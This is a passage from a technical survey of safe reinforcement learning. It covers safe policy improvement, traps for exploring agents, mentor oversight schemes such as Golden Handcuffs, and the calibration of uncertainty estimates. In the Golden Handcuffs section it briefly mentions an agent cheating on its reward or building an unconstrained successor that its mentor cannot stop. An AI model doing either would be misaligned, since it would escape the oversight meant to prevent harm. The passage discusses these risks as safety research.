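Most of the exploration methods in the previous section start from something the designer already knows to be safe. A designer who has a trusted policy can also use it as the standard a new policy has to match, which is often easier to check than an absolute limit on harm. Alternatively, the designer can let the trusted policy, or a person, act in place of the agent whenever the agent is uncertain about what is safe.

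### Testing a new policy on old records

Many organisations have run a system under one policy for years and kept records of what happened. Safe policy improvement uses such records to compute a new policy π that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ,

where ρ is the true expected return, π_b is the trusted policy that produced the records, and ζ is a small permitted loss. The agent does not explore, so it does no damage while it learns. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give crop management and clinical tests as examples. A bad policy there could stay in use for years before anyone can assess the results.

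The guarantee covers only the return, relative to the trusted policy. If falls only lower the return, moving the delivery robot from the long route to the short one counts as a "safe improvement" even though it introduces falls. The designer then also needs a separate safety requirement. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that restricts the agent to provably safe actions. They build it from the dataset and knowledge of which states are safe, and apply it at every improvement step. The shield raised both average and worst-case performance, particularly with little data.

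In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement, which tests a new policy before anyone uses it:

1. The designer splits the records into two parts.
2. An algorithm computes a candidate policy from the first part.
3. The second part gives a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
4. If this bound is above the trusted policy's return, the candidate replaces the trusted policy. Otherwise nothing changes.

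HC-RLHF, the method for language models that returned either a tested model or "No Solution Found", has the same structure.

Step 3 estimates the candidate policy's return from records of the trusted policy, usually by importance sampling. This weights each recorded run by the probability that the candidate would choose its actions, divided by the probability that the trusted policy would. If human operators took the short route on 1% of trips, a candidate that always takes it gives those trips a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 0. The method needs no model of the environment, but the weights can become very large in long runs. Suppose the trusted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the candidate always takes the first. About one run in 1,024 matches the candidate over ten decisions, and about one in a million over 20.

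The resulting bounds can be very loose. In the experiments in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), the bound of Thomas and colleagues stayed close to zero at every sample size, while the paper's own bound rose to 0.85 on the same relative scale. It can take 10 million recorded runs to make a bound like Thomas and colleagues' tight.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the accept-or-keep rule repeatedly, comparing each new policy with the last accepted one, so performance should fall only if a test wrongly accepts a worse policy. If a developer accepts ten updates with δ = 5% each and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one update made driving worse could be as high as 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a δ of 0.5% per update, and therefore more data for each.

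### Comparing both policies under the same model

A designer could also run the test with a robust planner, accepting a new policy only if its worst-case return is above the trusted policy's best-case return. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that this test can reject a better policy. In its example, the new policy earns 1 more than the trusted one in a well-understood state. Both policies then take the same action in a second state, where the outcome is worth anything from −10 to +10. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the trusted policy's best case is +10, so the new policy fails the test although it is better by exactly 1 under every possible model. The trusted policy would also fail if compared with itself, because its worst case is −10.

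The mistake is to assume bad luck for one policy and good luck for the other when both face the same unknown world. Petrik and colleagues instead maximise the worst-case difference:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_b, P) ].

The trusted policy scores 0, so the solution cannot be worse than the trusted policy if the uncertainty set 𝒫 contains the true model. Uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels out.

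The best solution may have to randomise. Suppose action A improves on the trusted policy by 1 under one model and by 0 under another, and for action B it is the other way round. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected improvement of 0.5 under either model.

Even calculating the worst-case difference for a given policy is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the model as exact wherever the agent does what the trusted policy would do. The trusted policy's return is then the same under every model, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP in which only departures from the trusted policy are uncertain. This is reasonable if the records contain plenty of data on the trusted policy's actions. Laroche and colleagues object that if the trusted policy has some chance of taking each action, the approximation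 removes all uncertainty and the method treats the whole estimated model as exact.

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on a model of customers using a website, averaging over 40 runs. With few samples, it improved on the trusted policy far more than the other methods did, while planning with the estimated model could be much worse than keeping the trusted policy. In a second test, the agent bought and sold energy using a battery. The physics of the battery was known, so only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain, rather than the outcomes of 1,000 state-action pairs. The approximation did best in most cases, but the results were averaged over only five runs.

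### Copying the trusted policy where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues found a simpler way to use the same idea. Their algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), needs the trusted policy's action probabilities and a threshold N for the number of observations:

1. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records.
2. For every pair with fewer than N observations, the new policy must choose the action exactly as often as the trusted policy does.
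3. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action that looks best under the estimated model.
4. It recalculates the values of all states under the new policy and repeats step 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose the trusted policy chooses actions A, B, C and D in some state with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In 60 recorded visits to this state, the actions were chosen 24, 18, 12 and 6 times. If N = 10, D has been tried too few times, so the new policy must keep choosing it 10% of the time and may put the other 90% on the best of A, B and C. A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy choose D less often, but never more. This variant has no proof of safety, but in experiments it was usually safer and performed better than the original.

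The main test was a grid of 25 squares in which the agent had to reach the opposite corner. A move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The trusted policy had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of records, used every method to train a policy on each set, and looked at the average policy and the worst 1%.

Planning with the estimated model improved the average but often produced a terrible policy, even from very large datasets. The trusted policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and a lucky outcome made them look excellent. SPIBB rules out changes based on so little data. A variant without a proof stayed above the trusted policy even in the worst 1% of cases, and the version with a proof did slightly less well. The high-confidence test was also nearly safe, but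 its best version used δ = 0.9, which required only 10% confidence.

The robust planner did worst. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of going to the goal. Its safety test also failed every time, so a user who followed the test would have kept the trusted policy. The usual L1 formula explains why. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 10%, a state-action pair with 12 or fewer observations has an error bound above 2, the largest possible L1 distance. The planner must then assume that the action could lead anywhere. Since it maximizes the guaranteed return, it avoids all such actions, including those on the way to the goal. SPIBB takes a rare action exactly as often as the trusted policy does, so it doesn't need an estimate of where that action leads and needs data only for the changes it makes.

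How much SPIBB helps depends on the quality of the trusted policy. In random MDPs with 50 states, planning with the estimated model alone beat a poor trusted policy even with small datasets. When the trusted policy was close to the optimum, only the SPIBB methods stayed acceptably close to it in the worst 1% of cases.

Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, using records of 10,000 to 30,000 steps and 300 training runs. Exact counts are meaningless when states are continuous, so they counted similar states as partial observations. The ordinary algorithm, DQN, had a much lower average return than the trusted policy, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved the average at thresholds of at least 1 and the worst 10% at thresholds of at least 8.

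### How many observations the proof requires

These thresholds are far lower than the theory demands. The theorem for SPIBB permits a loss of

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log(2SA · 2^S / δ) ) − (improvement under the estimated model),

where V is the largest possible return, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the 25-square grid with N = 20, γ = 0.95 and δ = 10%, the first term is 126, although no return in that task can exceed 1. The good results in the experiments are therefore evidence about the algorithm, not confirmation of a meaningful guarantee.

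*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightened the bound considerably. The bound contained the term 2^S because an action might lead to any of the S states. The paper replaces each action that has many outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no questions: did it lead to the first state, and if not, to the second, and so on. Each question has two answers, so 2^S shrinks to 2² = 4. The chain adds states, but these only change SA to S²A² inside the logarithm. The algorithm stays the same because the chain is used only in the proof.

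The table shows how many observations each state-action pair needs for a permitted loss of 0.1, with four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 10%, before subtracting any estimated improvement.

| Number of states | Original bound | Bound with yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |

A further refinement replaces the L1 inequality with exact limits for the probability of an event with two outcomes. It still requires over 10 million observations per pair for 100 states, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice. They used their result to choose lower thresholds with the same theoretical loss, such as 11 instead of 20 on the grid. With the refined bound, SPIBB needed about half as much data to begin improving on the trusted policy.

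*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) changes the policy only in densely visited states, and its bounds do not grow with the number of states and actions. Simão extends the guarantee to data collected under an unknown policy, such as decisions made by human staff, by estimating that policy from the data.

If the records are too limited, the operator can collect more while staying close to the trusted policy. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) studies this for single decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. To guarantee at least 80% of the trusted policy's expected reward, whatever the actions' expected rewards, the operator must choose each action at least 80% as often as before. The other 20% of choices can be used for testing. Suppose the trusted policy chooses three actions with probabilities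 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the new policy would use 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both policies choose the third action equally often, so it cannot affect the comparison. The operator should use the entire 20% on the second action, which raises its share from 10% to 28%, compared with 16% if the operator ran the new policy on 20% of occasions.

None of this helps with actions that the trusted policy never takes. If the operators always sent the robot by the long route, SPIBB gives the short route a probability of zero forever. Somebody has to try the short route to learn more about it, and the effects of some trials cannot be undone.

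### Traps and the agent that tries everything

A trap is a state from which the agent can never regain good performance, such as the crater in which Moldovan and Abbeel's rover got stuck. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

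The agent is never reset, and its environment can be anything a computer could simulate, including worlds whose rules change over time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has value 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value still achievable from its current situation. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still satisfies it if it eventually acts as well as the trap allows.

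The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value never approaches 1. Under this assumption, any event is certain either to happen eventually or to become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring from which some fixed plan would cause the event with probability at least ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with much power over the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

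The proof has two parts. The first shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose there is a plan that the agent could start in a recurring situation but carries out only a limited number of times, say five.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until somebody carries out the plan a sixth time. After that, every reward is 1 forever.
3. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it has exactly the same experiences in both environments and behaves in the same way.
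4. In the second environment, a value of 1 is repeatedly within reach, but by the No Heaven assumption the agent's own value stays below 1.
5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the starting point. So it must carry out the plan infinitely often.

If each attempt at a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε > 0, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.005% after 10,000 attempts.

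A similar result holds for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that the theorem applies to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without the No Heaven assumption. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long an agent's destruction can take. An agent could explore so slowly that it is destroyed only long after any period its designer cares about, but it would then also learn slowly.

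### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, which simply maximises expected reward under its beliefs and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, whose beliefs cover all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's reluctance to explore reasonable in light of their result.

They illustrate it with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to this time never coming and 25% to it having already come, with the rest spread over later times. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability it assigns to the time never coming rises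 to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 101, the agent loses half of the possible reward from then on, much like the delivery robot that always takes the long route.

A Bayes-optimal agent can be cautious, but is not guaranteed to be. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that AIXI's initial beliefs determine whether it avoids traps or enters them. A designer who wants a guarantee would have to choose those beliefs well, and there is no general method for doing so.

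A different objection is that an agent with a good model can explore safely. It may be confident that a new floor will hold even if it is unsure how fast it can cross it. The methods in the previous section explore in this way, and the theorem does not apply to them because they assume a great deal in advance. A known smoothness limit, for example, rules out the hypothetical environment in which the sixth attempt suddenly leads to paradise.

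The disagreement is therefore about how much a designer can rule out. For a rover on mapped terrain, the assumptions are plausible. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with advanced agents in the real world, which is not a fully observable MDP with a finite number of states. They warn that an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in one that has them. If the designer can rule out nothing, the agent must either leave some things unlearned or risk being destroyed.

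### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues take a third option, in which a mentor explores for the agent. When their agent, Mentee, acts for itself, it always takes the action that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's behaviour. If Mentee's planning horizon is bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

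This guarantee is that Mentee will perform as well as the mentor, not as well as possible. The mentor does not have to be an expert, and in a small simulated environment with traps, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But the designer has to trust the mentor not to cause the harm in question. The mentor also limits what Mentee is sure to learn. If the mentor always takes the long route, the delivery robot is guaranteed a return of 6, but the mentor teaches it nothing about the short route. If the mentor sometimes takes the short route, the mentor risks falling in the robot's place.

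A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the mentor can recognise every dangerous action in time. In complex environments, though, a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. A mentor who takes control, by contrast, needs to know only one safe way to act.

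According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy obtained a stronger result, finite total regret, by assuming an MDP with a finite number of states and a mentor who always has some chance of choosing the best action. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. This approach fails in general environments, where the same situation may never occur twice.

Mentee's guarantee concerns performance and does not prevent the agent's own reward-seeking actions from causing an unprecedented disaster. Cohen and Hutter addressed this in 2020 with a pessimistic agent, which evaluates each policy under the worst of its most plausible world models. It resembles the robust planner, but its uncertainty set is drawn from all computable environments. Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also defers to a mentor. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, the agent eventually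 performs as well as its one mentor, but with no bound on how long this takes. The agent also avoids unprecedented events, though the strength of that guarantee depends on the environment's complexity.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain pessimism in a simpler way. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as nothing unusual happens. It then sees trying anything new as risking a large loss for little gain, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs".

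At each step, the agent follows these rules:

1. If its expected value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln(t) / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

An optimal agent must try everything because an untried plan might lead to perfect rewards. The safety proof uses nearly the same argument, but with very bad rewards instead of perfect ones. The agent's beliefs include environments that behave normally until some recognisable event happens and then give a reward of −L forever. The agent cannot rule out such an environment from experience before the event occurs. If it gives the environment a probability q, the expected value after the event is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 1,999, a probability of 0.1% brings this bound down to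 −1, which is low enough for the agent to call in a mentor.

The probability an event receives depends on its complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that can detect it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent's own reward-maximising policy never triggers the event before a mentor does. The guarantee is unusually broad because it covers every simple event at once, including forms of cheating on the reward that nobody has thought of, so the designer does not have to name the event in advance.

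The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor. Its regret over T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), so its average regret per step approaches zero. Mentors are also in control less often over time, but the decline is slow if the agent plans far ahead. For γ = 0.99, the second rule alone has the following effect.

| Step | Chance of a mentor taking over | Length of mentor's turn | Share of steps under a mentor |
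|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

There is a tradeoff here between safety and speed of learning. The performance bound limits the sum of squared shortfalls and includes the term 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). That sum can never exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 216(L + 1)⁶. Even under the very favourable assumptions that a 20-bit program can detect the event and that C is zero, L must be about a million, and the bound becomes informative only after about 10³⁸ steps. The agent might perform much better than its bound, but no experiment has tested this.

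No experiment could test the exact agent, because neither its beliefs about all possible programs nor the value in the first rule can be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen report that Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that a program can detect quickly leads to an algorithm that is computable but still very slow. They suggest training neural networks to approximate the agent.

They also list problems that a faster algorithm would not solve. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may also avoid achievements that no mentor could reach. The mentors must never cause the harmful event, even when they take over in a situation the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor could be powerless to stop.

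### Knowing when to ask

A practical agent needs a computable signal for when to call the mentor. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that agents will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, and that no amount of data from familiar situations can resolve the ambiguity in some of them. For example, if a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop, its training is equally compatible with breaking a vase, avoiding it or not caring about it. Having a human supervise every action would be too slow and expensive for many agents, so Plaut wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations themselves, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

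Plaut and colleagues also proved in 2025 that an agent can learn from a mentor with both its average regret and its rate of queries approaching zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that the agent can apply what the mentor does in one state to similar states. This assumption plays the same role as smoothness in safe exploration.

Their experiments show how hard the recognition step is. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, succeeding about 95% of the time. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, as skilfully as before. Plaut and colleagues then let the agent call a mentor, who took over for the rest of the level, and compared several rules for when to call.

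The two best rules were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability under its own policy, and in the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin. More sophisticated detectors, including an ensemble of networks, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. The fixed-probability rule also depends on the wrong goal being harmless, as running to the wall is in CoinRun. If the agent were doing damage in the meantime, help would often come too late.

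## When the stated uncertainty is wrong

Agents that ask for help when uncertain and agents that plan for the worst plausible model both depend on their own estimates of uncertainty. If the true environment lies outside the set of models the agent considers plausible, the safety guarantee does not apply, and more data may only make the agent more confident in a wrong answer. The set can be wrong because a constant in the proof is wrong, the neural networks used to build the set share a mistake, or the environment has changed. Even a correct guarantee does not cover harms left out of the cost function.

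### The norm bound in Gaussian process guarantees

Many safe exploration methods model what they do not know with a Gaussian process. Its error margin at a point x is β standard deviations, where

β = B + (a term that depends on the noise, the data and δ).

B is an upper bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm, and it is the "complexity bound" in the theorems for SafeMDP, ActSafe and SBSRL. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions made by adding up bumps of a fixed shape. For bumps with heights α_i at points x_i,

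norm² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j),

where the kernel k is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones.

A function with one bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. If it also has a dip of depth 4 far away, its norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. An agent that has measured only the area around the bump would estimate the norm at about 3. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that finite data in general give only an underestimate of the norm.

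*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when B is wrong. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a few parameters, such as those of a controller, in as few trials as possible. SafeOpt, a popular safe version, expands its safe set by the same rule as SafeMDP. The test ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, using 20 trials per run and δ = 1%. One version of SafeOpt ignored B and set β = 2, as the SafeMDP experiment did.

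| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

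With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below the promised 1%, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times the promised rate. An engineer has only one machine and does not know whether it resembles the worst function. Doubling the correct B avoided violations but stopped two thirds of the runs before they explored anything.

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. They argue that engineers have no practical way to derive B from what they know about a machine, but often know how fast a quantity can change. LoSBO accepts a setting x if some measurement y at a safe setting x′ satisfies

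y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E bounds the measurement error, L bounds the rate of change and h is the safety threshold. The delivery robot used this rule to certify cornering speeds. If E and L are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting. The Gaussian process only decides which safe setting to try next, so a wrong B can slow down learning but cannot cause harm.

In the experiment, LoSBO used a correct L, calculated from the true function with 10% added, so the results do not show what happens if an engineer underestimates L. In the cornering example, the robot assumed an L of 50 cm per extra metre per second and, with an error allowance of 2 cm, certified 1.1 m/s as safe after its first test. If the slide really grew by 120 cm per extra metre per second, it would reach 22 cm at that speed, and the robot would hit the kerb.

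*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physics or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials on the machine would be circular, because those trials already have to be safe. LoSBO also requires a known maximum for the noise, and there is no proof that it finds the best setting it could safely reach.

### Estimating the norm from data

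Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm bound but recalculate it after every trial:

1. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far.
2. It calculates the norm of each function and ranks the results.
3. It discards a limited number of the largest norms, about 78 with the settings in the experiments, and uses the largest remaining one as B.
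4. If a neural network trained on similar problems predicts a larger norm, the algorithm discards fewer or uses the network's prediction.

With these settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that every trial is safe with a probability of at least 89%. The random functions become more alike as measurements accumulate, so the bound tightens.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. If the generator rarely produces deep dips far from the data, B may be too small when the true function has one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed and that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about it. The designer therefore has to guess what a typical function looks like instead of guessing B directly.

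The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 test functions (1%), well within the permitted 10%. But the test functions were also sums of randomly placed bumps, so the result provides little evidence of how the estimate performs on other kinds of functions. An earlier method, introduced in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), relied on the average norm of the random functions being higher than the true norm.

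*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still describes finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative as an open problem. A common workaround is to multiply the norm estimated from data by a safety factor. In the example with the hidden dip, the factor would have to be at least 5/3, but the data would not show this. The kernel and its settings can also be wrong, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites safety violations from badly chosen settings.

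Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm more rigorously for functions that a designer can evaluate safely and without noise. They fit a function through more and more points, track how the norm of the fit grows, and extrapolate to infinitely many points. For one sine wave with a true norm of 4.49880, their "upper bound" was 4.49873, which is slightly too low, so the extrapolation gives an estimate and not a proved bound. The method also needs a dense grid, with up to 6,561 points for two inputs in the tests, so it suits a controller that a computer can evaluate in advance better than a robot that has to make every measurement physically.

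### Neural networks that agree and are wrong

The versions of ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL that control complex robots replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and use the networks' disagreement to estimate uncertainty. But networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, which their disagreement would not reveal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the policy searches for actions with a high predicted return, so it can find and exploit mistakes that make the model too optimistic.

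*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured how well disagreement reflects error in a published model of a four-legged robot. Over 100-step predictions, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the true value was within one stated standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated model. If the errors were normally distributed, the stated standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

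One reason is that the five networks share a trunk and have separate output layers, so information lost in the trunk cannot show up as differences between their predictions. Another is that each network receives the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which prevents their differences from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the 4.6% rose to 33%.

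Each network also estimates the environment's noise, σ, and this estimate collapses for a different reason. Training draws a random prediction μ + σz, where z has mean 0 and variance 1, and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. The average penalty is

(y − μ)² + σ²,

which is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the environment is. The published method does not use this estimate when it trains a policy. It subtracts the disagreement from the reward, and a larger weight can correct for a constant error in scale. A cost limit that must hold under every plausible model depends on the actual size of the uncertainty. Singh trained no policy, so the effect on a robot's behaviour remains unmeasured.

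Models that learn from camera images can fail in a way that is harder to notice. These models compress each image into a small internal state and predict how that state will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) had such models predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks. From unfamiliar starting states, the predicted runs drifted back towards situations common in training. The networks' predictions agreed there, so the stated uncertainty fell even though the predicted run no longer matched reality. For instance, a model might predict that a robot about to tip over would be walking normally a moment later.

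When the familiar situations had high rewards, the model also overestimated the return. By contrast, a model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds became unstable on unfamiliar ground and showed high uncertainty. Berger and colleagues caution that their visual evidence for the drift is qualitative.

Other work is more favourable to ensembles. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) finds that ensembles other than random forests are well calibrated in classification. *UNIQ* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement a reliable indicator of unfamiliar situations, but notes that its scale depends on the task. This is compatible with Singh's result, since a measure can rank situations correctly without matching the size of the error.

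### What recalibration restores

The obvious remedy is to multiply the stated standard deviation by a factor fitted to recorded errors. Singh fitted one factor for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. About the right share of errors then fell within one standard deviation, but errors larger than two standard deviations, which matter most for safety, were still more common than stated.

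Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution:

1. The designer sets aside recorded data that the model has not been trained on.
2. The model makes a prediction for each case, and the designer records the size of its error.
3. The designer sorts the errors and takes the one at the required confidence level. With 99 errors and a confidence of 95%, this is the 95th smallest.
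4. Every new prediction gets an interval of this size on either side.

The interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%, however poor the model is. This requires only that the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely.

This probability is an average over all situations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 situations are at the edge of a staircase. If the interval is wrong in all 10 and in 40 of the others, it is still right 95% of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about rare, safety-critical cases. It adds that an interval is not a reachability guarantee, since it does not show which states the agent can reach over a whole run.

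According to *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), a learning agent also breaks the exchangeability condition every time it updates its policy, because the new policy produces different runs. The paper proposes widening the safety radius by β_T times the largest change in the policy, where β_T is an upper bound on how strongly the environment can react. If the old radius is 50 cm, the policy changes by at most 0.1 and β_T is 200 cm, the new radius is 70 cm. This correction adds β_T to the constants that someone has to know.

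Other remedies need similar knowledge. Designers can give more weight to recorded cases that resemble the new conditions, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the required probability ratios are hard to evaluate with many variables. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses such weights and acknowledges a gap in coverage when the assumption behind them fails. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes intervals wide enough for every distribution within a stated distance of the recorded one. If the total variation distance between the old and new conditions is 0.1, a 95% interval may be right only 85% of the time. To guarantee 95% at a distance of 0.03, the interval would have to be right 98% of the time under the old conditions. At distances above 0.05, even an interval that was always right under the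 old conditions might fall short of 95%.

### SHAPO: caution without a guarantee

Some methods use uncertainty to make learning more careful without claiming a bound. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, change how a policy learns from its latest batch of experience:

1. The algorithm finds a small change to the policy that would make it perform worse.
2. It calculates how to improve this worse policy.
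3. It applies that improvement to the original policy.

Suppose a policy takes a harmful action 1% of the time, and the worse version takes it 2% of the time. For a simple two-action policy, the push away from the action is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the action's probability, so SHAPO makes it about twice as strong. If a rare action looks good instead, the worse version takes it less often, so the push towards it is weaker.

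Mani and colleagues report that SHAPO improved both safety and return in several simulated tasks and made episodes with very high costs less common. They justify the size of the change with a normal distribution over the policy's parameters, which follows from statistical theory for large numbers of independent samples, but they acknowledge that successive steps of a reinforcement learning run are correlated. The method also considers only nearby policies, not alternative environments, so it does not show that the true cost stays below a limit.

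### When the environment changes

A bound based on old data can be false if the environment has changed. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples for self-driving vehicles. The agent itself can cause the change. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles may drive more aggressively around them. The vehicles' earlier safety record would then overstate how safe they are.

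An agent can often detect a change from its prediction errors before an accident happens. Suppose the delivery robot predicts its slide at each corner, with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Over 50 corners, the interval should miss 2.5 times on average. If new floor wax raises the miss rate to 20%, the chance of at least seven misses in 50 corners is 90%, compared with about 1% on the old floor. The robot can therefore return to the long route if it records seven misses within 50 corners.

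*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adjusts the intervals as the agent runs and blocks actions that leave too little room for error. If the prediction could be wrong by 10 cm and the safety margin changes by at most 1 cm per centimetre of error, the agent must keep a predicted margin of more than 20 cm. The proof assumes that the adjustment keeps the error rate close to its target. This is least likely to hold just after a sudden change, when the agent has not yet seen the errors that would widen its intervals.

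Gradual change is easier to include in the model. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) makes time an input to the Gaussian process, so older measurements have less influence on predictions about the present. The method still requires a known bound on the norm of the function, which now also changes over time.

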